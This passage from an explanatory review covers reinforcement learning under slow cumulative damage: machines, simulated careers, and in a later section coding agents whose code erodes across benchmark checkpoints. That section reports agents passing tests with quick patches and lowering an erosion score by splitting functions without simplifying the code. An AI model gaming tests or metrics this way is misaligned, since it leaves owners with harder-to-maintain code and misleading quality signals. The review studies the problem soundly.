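with a small step size $\eta$. The multiplier is a damage price that rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier of this kind replaces a hand-set penalty on energy use and finds a separate value for each vehicle and task.

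With a budget of 0.001, the example machine should run fast in a third of its episodes and gently in the rest. It then earns 9,333 over 1,000 episodes, compared with 9,000 if it always runs gently and 5,000 if it runs fast and breaks halfway. The multiplier settles near 667, the value at which the two speeds are equally good, but it may not settle smoothly. When the multiplier is slightly above 667, the agent always runs gently and uses half the budget, so the multiplier falls. When it is slightly below, the agent always runs fast and uses twice the budget, so it rises. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such oscillations as typical of this update and mentions a refinement that damps them.

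The survey also includes a small simulated example, a factory with a carbon budget of 31.35. Adding the budget cut the learned policy's emissions from 99.1 to 28.4 and its earnings from 257.8 to 178.4, with a learned penalty of 1.40 per unit. The policy used 91% of its allowance because, as with the load limits on the wind turbines, staying further below the limit earns no extra reward.

Using the whole damage budget is right for a machine that only has to last until a certain date, but it can be wrong if the owner can replace the machine. If a replacement costs 1,000, the mixed policy nets 9.33 − 1 = 8.33 per episode, less than the 8.5 from always running gently. If a replacement costs only 100, the same budget is too strict, and the owner would do better to run the machine fast. An owner who sets a damage budget therefore still has to work out what damage costs, unless the machine really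 must last until a set date.

The length of the budget period also matters. A strict limit on each episode forbids a hard run even after months of gentle use. An annual limit permits one, but the agent has to observe how much of the allowance is left. If unused allowance expires at the end of the year, the agent has a reason to use it up in December, for much the same reason that Pardo's agent jumps into the trap.

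The multiplier controls only the average, so it can't guarantee that any one machine survives. *Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of controllers that decide how long to wait before their next action, used a multiplier with a violation budget of 0.01. The best version of its pendulum controller still broke the hard limit 8% of the time, and the final version broke it 43% of the time on average, with very large differences between training runs.

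A trainer can enforce a strict limit by blocking actions that would break it. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) learns how heavily to penalize energy use by radio base stations, but also forces a station off once its remaining energy can't cover another step. The block applies only after training, so that the agent can learn from its violations. The same rule could stop a machine from running fast once too little of its damage allowance remained, if the damage is measured.

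### When the agent can also order repairs

If the agent controls maintenance as well as use, it can decide whether to avoid damage or repair it. Every half-day, Bellani and colleagues' agent chooses either one of eight load levels for a pump or a planned repair that makes the pump as good as new. Demand for the pump's output varies and is higher by day. The agent's average reward was 41.93, about 2% higher than the 40.93 and 41.13 from two simple rules whose repair thresholds the researchers had tuned.

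The agent learned to repair mostly at night and to let the crack grow longer before a repair when demand was high. At some low levels of demand, it also ran a worn pump harder than a new one. Bellani and colleagues attribute one such case to the large loss of remaining life when the crack is short. That seems doubtful, because in their crack model a given load uses up roughly the same share of the pump's life at any crack length. They call another case counter-intuitive. Errors in the learned values may explain both.

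With several machines, the agent can also choose which one takes the damage. *Aircraft fleet readiness optimisation using reinforcement learning* (Vos, Peng and Wang, 2023) simulated two aircraft with one easy and one damaging mission to fly each day. Every training episode started with random crack lengths. The learned policy scored 10% higher than a rule that assigns missions at random and repairs at a fixed threshold. It scored 4% higher than a rule that keeps the two aircraft equally worn, so that rule gave more than half of the gain over random assignment without any learning.

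Equal wear is a good aim when one trip can replace every battery on a bridge. It is a poor aim in the problem that *Planning or Learning* (2026) describes, where one crew maintains a fleet of bearings and can service only one at a time. If all the bearings wear out together, most of them have to wait, and some may fail before the crew reaches them. The agent should stagger the wear instead, which it can do only if it observes the damage to every bearing.

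Zhang and colleagues combine most of these ideas in a 25-year simulation of a 15-megawatt floating wind turbine, which tracks damage to the blades, generator, tower and mooring lines separately. Each day the agent can run the turbine normally, send a ship to repair at least two components, or reduce the turbine's power. Reducing power slows the wear on a component that is due for repair until a second one is also due, so that one voyage can repair both. The reward gives equal weight to health, cost, energy and carbon emissions.

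The researchers compared this agent with a second learned agent that could schedule repairs but not reduce power, and with a fixed rule that repairs each component when its health falls below a threshold.

| | Fixed repair rule | Learned repairs only | Learned repairs and reduced power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (€ million) | 18.8 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| Lost production (thousand MWh) | 116 | 88 | 64 |
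| Energy produced (million MWh) | 1.48 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| Average health (1 is best) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The second agent uses the same learning method, so comparing against it is a fair test of reduced power. Adding reduced power cut the total cost by 14.7%. (The paper's abstract gives 18.7%, which doesn't match its own totals.) About half of the saving came from spending less on ships and repairs, and the other half came from losing less production, so running the turbine below full power at times increased the energy it produced over its life. The energy totals need some caution, though, because the fixed rule produced 181,000 MWh less than the joint policy but lost only 52,000 MWh more, which is too little to explain the gap.

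Zhang and colleagues also retrained the agent with other discount factors. Its overall score was 0.828 with a factor of 0.98, 0.840 with 0.99, 0.841 with 0.995 and 0.837 with 0.999, while the training time rose from 15 hours to 48. They conclude that 0.99 covers the 200 to 300 days between interventions, but by the usual rule of thumb it covers only 100 days, and a cost 250 days away has a weight of 8%. The scores are more likely flat because the model requires every component's probability of failure to stay at or below 10%. This limit forces a repair long before a breakdown, so the agent doesn't have to foresee one.

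No physical turbine has run under this policy, and the results for the pump, the aircraft and the bridge sensors also come from simulation. Some of the inputs are real. Zhang and colleagues used decades of wind and wave records, and Jeong and colleagues used solar data for the site of the bridges. Vos and colleagues fitted their crack model to laboratory tests in which 68 aluminium panels cracked under a constant load that no agent controlled.

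## Why learners given a whole lifetime still overwork early

Boundary values and damage budgets make short episodes reflect a longer life. In a simulator, a trainer can instead make one episode last a whole working life. Maass and Janzen, who simulated the bricklayer, tried this in May 2026 without discounting. The agents still either overworked early or lost the job long before their bodies wore out.

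### Two simulated careers

The bricklayer works from age 16 to 65. Each year, the agent divides its time among seven activities and decides how hard to work at each. Laying blocks earns the most and does the most harm. Coordinating the site earns less than half as much, with about one eighteenth of the hazard. In the second career, a basketball power forward plays 20 seasons and retires at 38. This agent has six activities, of which playing close to the basket is the most rewarding and the most harmful.

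The hidden state includes the damage and the condition of the cartilage pad in the knee, which starts at 1 and falls. Once the cartilage's condition drops below 0.6, it deteriorates faster and faster. Damage reduces earnings only when it exceeds 0.3, which is also the threshold for the warning signal.

A career can also end early because of the agent's work history, which it can't observe. A bricklayer who spends less than 15% of their time laying blocks over five years loses the job. The basketball team releases a player whose core activity falls below 12% over three seasons.

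A low return could therefore mean that the agent lost its job or that it kept the job but ruined its knee. Maass and Janzen measure the two separately. *Completion* means reaching the end of the career. *Optimality*, assessed only for agents that complete the career, means doing as well as a reference computed by a planner. The planner works backwards from the final year to find the best level of effort for each combination of age, damage and joint condition. Unlike the agent, it has full access to the hidden damage.

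| | Bricklayer | Basketball player |
|---|---|---|
| End of a full career | 65 | 38 |
| Average exit age, ordinary training | 27.8 | 22.6 |
| Average exit age, longer simulated careers | 24.7 | 21.2 |
| Full careers once the mix of activities was fixed | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Runs that overworked early | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Final joint condition, overworking runs | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Final joint condition, planned reference | 0.79 | 0.76 |

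The two careers use the same simulation engine with different settings, so their matching results are weaker evidence than matching results from two independent simulators. Maass and Janzen also tested only one learning algorithm, PPO.

### Losing the job

Under ordinary training, all 2,000 of the bricklayer's test careers ended because the agent laid too few blocks. Maass and Janzen then let the training careers continue after the agent lost the job, so that it could reach old age, and deducted 1 for each year with too little block laying. This made the results worse. When they tested these agents with the job rule back in force, half of the 20 runs ended at age 21, the earliest age at which the rule can apply.

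Maass and Janzen argue that the penalty drove block laying towards zero. That is hard to follow, because the penalty applies when the agent lays too few blocks. A full year of the alternative with the highest reward yields at most about 0.8, which is less than the penalty. So these agents failed to learn the objective they were given. One possible reason is that the penalty is the same whether block laying takes up 1% or 14% of the year, so a small increase usually brings no benefit.

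Maass and Janzen copied the division of time from the planner and let the agent learn only how hard to work. All ten runs then lasted until 65, and so did ten more with ordinary training. But the planner's mix of activities always satisfies the job rule, so these agents couldn't lose the job by breaking it. The result shows that breaking the rule had been ending the careers, but not that an agent can learn to avoid breaking it.

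The early exits under ordinary training may have a simpler cause. The training software keeps a running average of the yearly reward, which Maass and Janzen describe as a way to reduce noise. If the software subtracts this average from each year's reward, the length of a career stops mattering. An agent that earns 0.6 a year has a return of 7.2 after 12 years and 29.4 after 49. Subtracting an average of 0.6 each year reduces both returns to zero.

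Maass found this problem in his later work on simulated floor layers. He lists almost the same training settings, calls them average-reward training, and reports that an agent trained this way loses nothing when its career ends early. If the same was true of the bricklayer, its early exits were at least partly due to the wrong objective, and the case that it failed to learn is weaker than it first seemed. But this can't explain the runs with longer simulated careers, because all the training careers in those runs had the same length.

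PPO agents can learn to sustain long careers in a similar simulation. Maass's trained floor layers worked until age 59.2 on average without any warning signal, under a rule that ended a career when total output fell too low. Adding the signal and a memory of it lengthened their careers by only 0.65 years and slightly reduced their output. Training over many lives had already taught them most of what they could learn from the signal.

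Maass and Janzen suggest replacing the bricklayer's late warning signal with one that adapts. Maass, Janzen and colleagues had already built such signals for a simulated body in *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (2026). They used an evolutionary search to choose what each artificial sensor responds to and kept the designs that led to good behaviour after training. They report 23% fewer high-risk actions. However, their reward also deducts the damage done at each step, so their agent, unlike the bricklayer, had a direct reason to be careful.

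### Finishing with a worn joint

With the mix of activities fixed, eight of the ten bricklayer runs learned nearly the same career. They worked at full effort at age 16 and slowed steadily to an effort of 0.22 by age 60, while the planned reference works at about 0.2 from the start. All eight runs settled on full effort for the first year of the career within about the first 1% of training.

To test whether the starting policy caused the early overwork, Maass and Janzen started ten runs at an effort of about 0.2. They had decided beforehand that six or more escapes from early overwork would confirm their explanation and that three or fewer would refute it. Four runs escaped, compared with two before. Two of the four used the same random seeds as the runs that had escaped before, so the lower starting effort changed the outcome of only two runs. One of those two finished with a joint condition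 of 0.54, hardly better than the overworking runs. The other six runs returned to full effort early in training.

This strong pull towards full effort raises the question of whether early overwork is a mistake at all. Maass and Janzen measure the gap in joint condition rather than return, and assume that the two rise together. But an agent can also protect its joint by working less, and the joint would be healthiest if the agent did no work. One of the runs with a gentler start finished with a joint condition of 0.846, better than the reference's 0.794, by working at an effort below 0.2, the lowest the planner could choose. Three basketball runs also finished at about 0.85, against 0.76 for their reference.

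Judging by the published reward formula, the overworking agents may even have earned more. Earnings rise with effort to the power 0.6, so a year at an effort of 0.2 earns 38% as much as a year at full effort. A whole career at that pace earns about as much as 19 years of full effort on a healthy knee. A worker who never slows down should finish with a damage state of about 0.75. If damage builds up evenly, it takes about 20 years to reach 0.3, where earnings start to fall. An agent that works hard early could therefore nearly match the reference's lifetime earnings by its mid-thirties, with three decades of work left.

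There is some evidence against this reading. Maass and Janzen separately searched 15,000 career plans, and the best had the same return as the reference. The simulator may also differ from the formula, since each activity uses energy and the formula leaves this out. Publishing the returns of both policies would settle the question. Until then, the experiment shows that the agents wore out their knees more than the planner did, but not that they failed to maximise their reward.

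### The first update

Maass and Janzen explain early overwork with a simplified model. A career has $H$ steps, and damage $D$ starts at 0. At each step, the agent chooses an effort $e$, either high ($e_H$) or low ($e_L$), earns $e^\beta(1-D)^2$, and adds $\kappa e$ to the damage. PPO, a policy-gradient method, makes actions more likely when higher returns follow them. Maass and Janzen ask which effort PPO's first update makes more likely.

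The agent begins by choosing either effort with probability one half, and the derivation assumes that it keeps choosing at random after the first step. A single parameter $\theta$ controls the first choice. The probability of high effort is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ starts at 0. At that point, the logarithm of an action's probability changes with $\theta$ at a rate of $+\tfrac12$ for high effort and $-\tfrac12$ for low effort. Policy-gradient methods multiply this rate by the return and average over the two choices. If $Q(e)$ is the expected return after starting with effort $e$, the expected update is proportional to

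$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,Q(e_H) - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,Q(e_L) = \tfrac14\left[Q(e_H)-Q(e_L)\right].$$

High effort earns $e_H^\beta - e_L^\beta$ more at once. It also does $\kappa(e_H-e_L)$ more damage, which lowers the reward at each of the $H-1$ later steps. Since $(1-D)^2$ falls by at most 2 per unit of damage, each later step loses at most $2\kappa\bar{e}(e_H-e_L)$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average of $e_H^\beta$ and $e_L^\beta$. The expected update must therefore favour high effort if

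$$e_H^\beta - e_L^\beta > 2(H-1)\,\kappa\,\bar{e}\,(e_H-e_L).$$

This holds for every career shorter than

$$H^* = 1 + \frac{e_H^\beta - e_L^\beta}{2\,\kappa\,\bar{e}\,(e_H-e_L)}.$$

Suppose the two efforts are 1 and 0.2, the exponent $\beta$ is 0.5 and the damage rate $\kappa$ is 0.05. Compared with low effort, high effort gains 0.553 immediately and loses at most 0.058 at each later step, so $H^*$ is about 10.5 steps.

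This doesn't show that the agent makes a mistake, because in this model the expected first update points in a sensible direction for both ten-step and 49-step careers. With these values, always working hard earns 6.2 over ten steps and always working gently earns 4.1, so high effort is a good choice. Over 49 steps, working gently earns 13.1 and working hard earns 7.2. Calculating the later losses exactly, instead of using the upper limit, shows that the expected first update favours low effort in careers of 13 steps or more.

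The condition also covers only the average direction of one update. Random variation can push a single run the other way, and later updates can reverse the first. The condition makes no prediction above $H^*$, where Maass and Janzen place all their bricklayer experiments because they calculate an $H^*$ of 10.8 and the shortest training career lasted 13 years. But they seem to have used too high a load, 0.9, when their own damage formula gives about 0.32. The lower load raises $H^*$ to about 29, so the condition would cover the experiments with 13 and 20 years but not those with 30 and 49.

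Maass and Janzen's main experimental evidence for this explanation is that the length of the training career made no difference. The overworking agents finished with a joint condition of 0.52 whether they had trained on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years. Maass and Janzen conclude that the first updates decide the outcome, before any long-term consequences can matter. But an agent whose training careers ended at age 29 slowed down on the same schedule as the others, even though it had no chance to learn how hard to work at 60. This suggests that part of the slowdown comes from something in the simulator, such as a limit on what a worn body can do.

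The basketball results are no clearer. The calculated $H^*$ lies between 6 and 14 seasons, depending on which kind of damage matters most. Agents trained on 15 seasons finished with slightly healthier joints than those trained on 7 or 10, which Maass and Janzen take as support for the boundary. But agents trained on 20 seasons, even further past the boundary, finished with joints about as healthy as those of agents trained on 7 or 10.

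### Crediting early actions for late damage

If an agent does fail to connect early effort with late damage, better *credit assignment* (working out which earlier actions caused a later reward) might help. Maass and Janzen discuss two families of methods for this but test neither.

The first is return redistribution, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *RUDDER*. They train a network to predict an episode's final return at every step. Each action then earns the change in that prediction:

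$$R_{t+1} = \hat{G}_t - \hat{G}_{t-1}$$

Here $\hat{G}_t$ is the predicted return after the action at step $t$. If an action makes a breakdown ten years later more likely, the prediction falls immediately, which penalises the action. Redistribution learns each step's share of the reward from data, whereas Wu and colleagues used a fixed formula to spread a tool's life reward.

For the machine that costs 1,000 to replace, a fast episode uses up 0.0015 more of its life than a gentle one. Over a long run, a perfect predictor would lower its forecast by 1.50 more after the fast episode, before counting earnings. The damage price gives the same difference, so an agent could in principle learn that price through redistribution, without a damage formula. If engineers already have a formula, they can penalise the damage directly, as *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery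 Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* does before a battery cycle closes.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged as long as each episode's total reward stays the same. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their method learned much faster than standard ones. They also describe a weakness in the method. If the final state shows how worn the machine is, the network can predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the actions that caused the wear. They also cannot guarantee that learning ends at the best policy, because it can settle on a stable but worse one.

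The second family works backwards from the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) asks how relevant an earlier action was, given what happened later. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the credit for action $a$ in state $s$, after a return of $Z$, as

$$1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, Z)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy chooses the action and $h$ is the probability that it had chosen the action, given the return. Suppose an agent works hard in its first year in half of all careers, but in 80% of those that end with a certain poor return. Hard work then gets a credit of $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 0.375$ for that return. If hard work were equally common whatever the return, its credit would be zero.

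$h$ is difficult to estimate. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raises the question of how to learn it from limited data, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses practical problems in estimating the ratio. Early overwork makes this harder, because once an agent always works hard in its first year, both probabilities are 1 and the credit is $1 - 1/1 = 0$, however badly the career ends. Redistribution has a similar problem, since a network trained only on hard starts has no data on what follows a gentle one. Eight of ten runs were at full effort within the first 1% of training, so either method would have to work very early or come with a way to keep the agent trying gentler starts.

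Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*. They simulated an app that can suggest exercise twice a day, six days a week. The goal is to improve how users feel about exercise, as measured by a weekly survey. A suggestion can help within the week, but too many can make the app seem less useful and reduce the benefit a week or more later. They built the simulator from records of 28 people and ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 users over 36 weeks.

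Standard learning did no better than sending suggestions at random, even with an added reward for keeping the app useful. Only the version that combined this reward with return redistribution beat random sending, and its gain was small except when the researchers strengthened the immediate benefit of a suggestion. Slow damage is the opposite case because its immediate signal is weak and its later effect is large.

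The redistribution also didn't properly test the delayed harm, because it divided each week's reward among that week's twelve decisions, while the harm from too many suggestions appeared in later weeks. The agent with redistribution mostly learned to move suggestions to the morning.

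## Coding agents that pass tests while the code gets worse

Software can carry damage from one task to the next, as a machine can. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands, and its score usually depends on whether its latest change passes some tests. It can often pass them by adding one more special case to a function that already has thirty, so whoever changes that function next has to understand thirty-one. Most coding benchmarks don't measure this damage because they give the agent a clean copy of a human-written project, test one change and discard the result, like a simulator that installs a new gearbox for every episode.

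Suppose a shortcut saves 10% of the work of one change but makes every later change take 1% more work. It saves work overall only if fewer than ten changes follow. As with a machine, the right amount of care depends on how long the owner will need the code.

Damage to code is only partly like wear in a machine part. Running a program doesn't wear it out, and a developer can reduce the damage by rewriting a bad function and using the tests to check that it still works. The damage also has no agreed unit. In Miner's rule, a part breaks when its damage reaches 1, but no particular level of untidiness makes a program fail. How much harm a design does also depends on what people ask for next. A search tool built only for Python may be fine until someone wants it to search Java.

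### Erosion and verbosity

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the files it left at the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has to rework it twice.

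Orlanski and colleagues want to measure the consequences of early design choices, so the agents must extend their own code. Replacing that code with a good reference solution between checkpoints would break the link between a choice and its consequences, as a reset does. For the same reason, the specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the tests stay hidden. A required internal structure or a visible test would give away part of the design.

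The researchers measure two kinds of decline. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of branches plus one. Each function $f$ gets a mass that also depends on its number of source lines (SLOC), and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

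$$m(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f)\,\sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)} \qquad\quad \text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{\mathrm{CC}(f) > 10} m(f)}{\sum_{f} m(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400 = 0.5. A new feature needs five more branches. If the agent adds them to the large function in 21 new lines, erosion rises to 0.58. If it puts them in a separate 25-line function, erosion falls to 0.47.

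*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are redundant:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that are wasteful or duplicated}}{\text{all lines}}$$

A line counts as wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns the researchers wrote, and a line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

The cut-off at 10 makes measured erosion easy to reduce. If the agent split the large function in the example into three functions, each with about a third of the branches, erosion would fall from 0.5 to zero, although the program would still make all the same decisions.

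### Results for older and newer models

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose sevenfold. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop that repeated the same two branches for each of seven options.

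No model solved any problem from start to finish. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail. The best model, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints by this standard and 28.1% when only the new tests counted.

Several models have come out since then. The table gives some of their scores from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, alongside scores for GPT 5.5 and the human projects that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison.

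| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
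| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

The best solve rate has risen by only three checkpoints out of 196. Verbosity has improved more, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting now writes less redundant code than the average human project. Erosion has hardly improved. The two models listed in the table at two settings both produced less eroded code at the higher setting, but that setting cost three to four times as much and didn't reliably solve more checkpoints.

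The human figures come from 473 open-source Python projects. The original 15 models averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, both about twice the human level. Human erosion varies little with a project's popularity, averaging 0.33 in hobby projects and 0.37 in the most popular ones.

Orlanski and colleagues also compared how fast the agents' code and human code declined, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each human project's history. Erosion rose in 53% of the human histories, and the typical rise per commit was about a fifth of the agents' rise per checkpoint. This comparison is weaker because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while two sampled commits could be separated by a one-line fix or a year of work on a mature program.

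### Asking for clean code and measuring it

Asking for better code helps at the start. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that lists bad habits to avoid, and another that requires a written plan first. These prompts cut initial erosion by up to 62% and initial verbosity by up to 35%, and raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average. The code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the run when it had the list of bad habits. With the same list, GPT 5.5 solved 9.2% of checkpoints instead of 14.8%.

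In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the code while the agent was still working on it. After each turn that changed the code, a tool listed any changed function with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify it. With four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. In a control group that got the same reminders without the measurements, final erosion ranged from 0.05 to 0.70 depending on the model. So the decline isn't inevitable, and regular feedback seems to prevent it better than one instruction at the start.

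However, most of the improvement came from splitting functions. Chapados and colleagues took the finished programs from both groups and merged each helper function that was used only once back into the code that called it. After this change, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. The total number of branches fell by 14% to 21% for those models, so the programs became somewhat simpler, but the erosion scores greatly overstated the improvement. The battery agents had a similar problem, since a policy could earn a better reward without doing less damage.

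The feedback had no clear effect on how many hidden tests the final programs passed, though one analysis suggests a small drop when the feedback also reported which lines the agent's own tests had missed. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in longer projects. That is possible, because the SlopCodeBench problems have only three to eight checkpoints, and the shortcut in the earlier example is still worth taking when so few changes follow.

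### Does worse code make later changes fail?

Low erosion is worth pursuing only if eroded code makes later work fail or cost more. Agents do worse on several benchmarks when they have to build on their own code, though erosion may not be the cause.

Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, took 963 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from six Python projects and arranged them into 168 tasks. Each task is a chain of 3 to 11 pull requests, about one to three weeks of work for a developer. In the isolated setting, the project returns to clean human code before each pull request. In the others, the agent's changes persist, and it gets the requests either one at a time or all at once. Isolated testing overstated the agents' success by up to 20 percentage points. Even when the agents passed the tests, they wrote more complex code than the human developers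 had, and a standard code checker found more problems to fix in it. (The later conference version of *Beyond Isolated Tasks* calls the benchmark SWE-STEP.)

Two other benchmarks show the same pattern. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) reports that most agents score 22 to 40 points higher when they extend a reference program than when they build and maintain their own. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine recent models chains of 5 to 15 large engineering requests. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step of a chain in 18.5% of its attempts. Across all nine, models completed 70.2% of steps after a successful step but only 14.1% after a failed one.

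These results don't show that badly structured code causes the failures. A bug left over from one step can make the next step's tests fail even if the code is well structured. Tests also accumulate along a chain, so an agent has more ways to fail. Some tasks are harder than others, which would make failures cluster even if no step affected the next. Zeng and colleagues propose starting each step from a correct solution to separate these causes, but haven't yet done so.

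Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method they call CodeThread. They deleted the bodies of the functions involved in existing benchmark tasks, and an agent rewrote the missing code until it passed the old tests. This produced two versions of each project, one with human code and one with agent code, that behaved the same on those tests. The same model then attempted the original task on both versions. The table gives the change in its success rate, in percentage points, when it built on agent code instead of human code.

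| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Some of these figures rest on very few tasks. FeatBench contributed only 16, so a change of 6.2 points is a single task, as is each change in the Multilingual row. The overall pattern is more convincing. In 454 cases, the model succeeded on only one of the two versions, and it was the human version in 64.3% of them, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

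Neither the complexity nor the length of the rewritten code, the usual measures of code quality, predicted which version would succeed. The clearest warning sign was a change in how the rewritten code checked inputs or handled errors, such as returning an empty value where the human code would have reported an error. When the rewrite contained such a change, the odds of the human version winning were 1.83 times as high. The old tests and the complexity scores did not detect these changes. A language-model judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to a change of this kind, and most remain unexplained.

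The follow-on tasks may also favour human code, because developers wrote the tasks and their tests for the original version. Agent code could therefore fail the tests because it differs from that version, even if it is no harder to maintain.

### How much messy code adds to the cost

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) is the most direct test of whether messy code takes more work. They made cleaner and messier versions of six projects that behaved the same, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete 33 tasks ten times on each version. In one pair, the code checker found 94 problems in the cleaner version and 2,825 in the messier one.

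The agent passed about 91% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92% on the messier code. But on the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. If cleaning up the code used as many tokens as ten ordinary tasks, a 7.1% saving would make up for that after about 140 more tasks. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the code checker, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefit.

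The saving came mainly from tasks that involved several parts of a program. In tasks centred on one very complex function or class, the cleaner version saved almost nothing, because the clean-up had spread the complexity over more functions and the agent had to look in more places. This weakens the case for using erosion to measure how much work later changes will take, since the easiest way to reduce erosion is to split up large functions.

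There is still little evidence that erosion and verbosity predict how much time or money agents will need for later changes. Orlanski and colleagues cite older research that links this kind of decline to slower and more expensive maintenance, but that research predates coding agents. None of these studies measured this for the fiftieth change to a program that an agent had let decline from the start, when the damage should matter most.

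### Evidence from companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence against a sudden fall in quality. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice the output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

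Reverts would probably not reveal slow damage, because people usually revert a change when it breaks something soon after it goes in. Nobody has a reason to undo a change that works but makes the next ten changes harder, and once other code depends on it, undoing it may be more work than living with it. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes are short-term measures that miss maintainability.

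People also had less opportunity to notice a decline. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organisations, where human reviewers typically looked at a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest, so reviewers were reading all changes less closely.

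Other field results are mixed. He and colleagues cite studies that link AI-written code to more technical debt and more frequent rewriting, but also a controlled experiment in which later developers had no extra trouble extending code written with AI help. In their own data, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Old code may be harder for agents to work on, but the newer projects also use more modern technology, which could explain the difference. A better test would track how much work it takes to change the same files year after year, but He and colleagues had no file-level records of changes.

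### Behaviour and training rewards

These studies measured what finished models do and did not examine how the companies trained them, so any link to training rewards is an inference, though a plausible one. If training scores each task separately and only by its tests, a quick patch that passes gets the same reward as a good design. Similarly, running the machine fast gets more reward than running it gently when the reward ignores wear.

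Other explanations also fit. Models may have picked up bad habits from the code they learned from. The standard SlopCodeBench prompt only asks the agent to solve the problem and keep track of the software its solution depends on, so the agent has little reason to prepare for later changes. In the feedback experiment, the same models kept their functions small when something prompted them to, so inability is at most part of the explanation.

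*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes two ways in which training might encourage verbosity. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour longer answers, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. But these findings concern the length of answers, not the quality of code, and a long answer can contain a short program. To test the link to code quality properly, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare the code they write. Some researchers have begun to reward code quality or train on chains of dependent tasks.

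## Language models managing a resource that can run out

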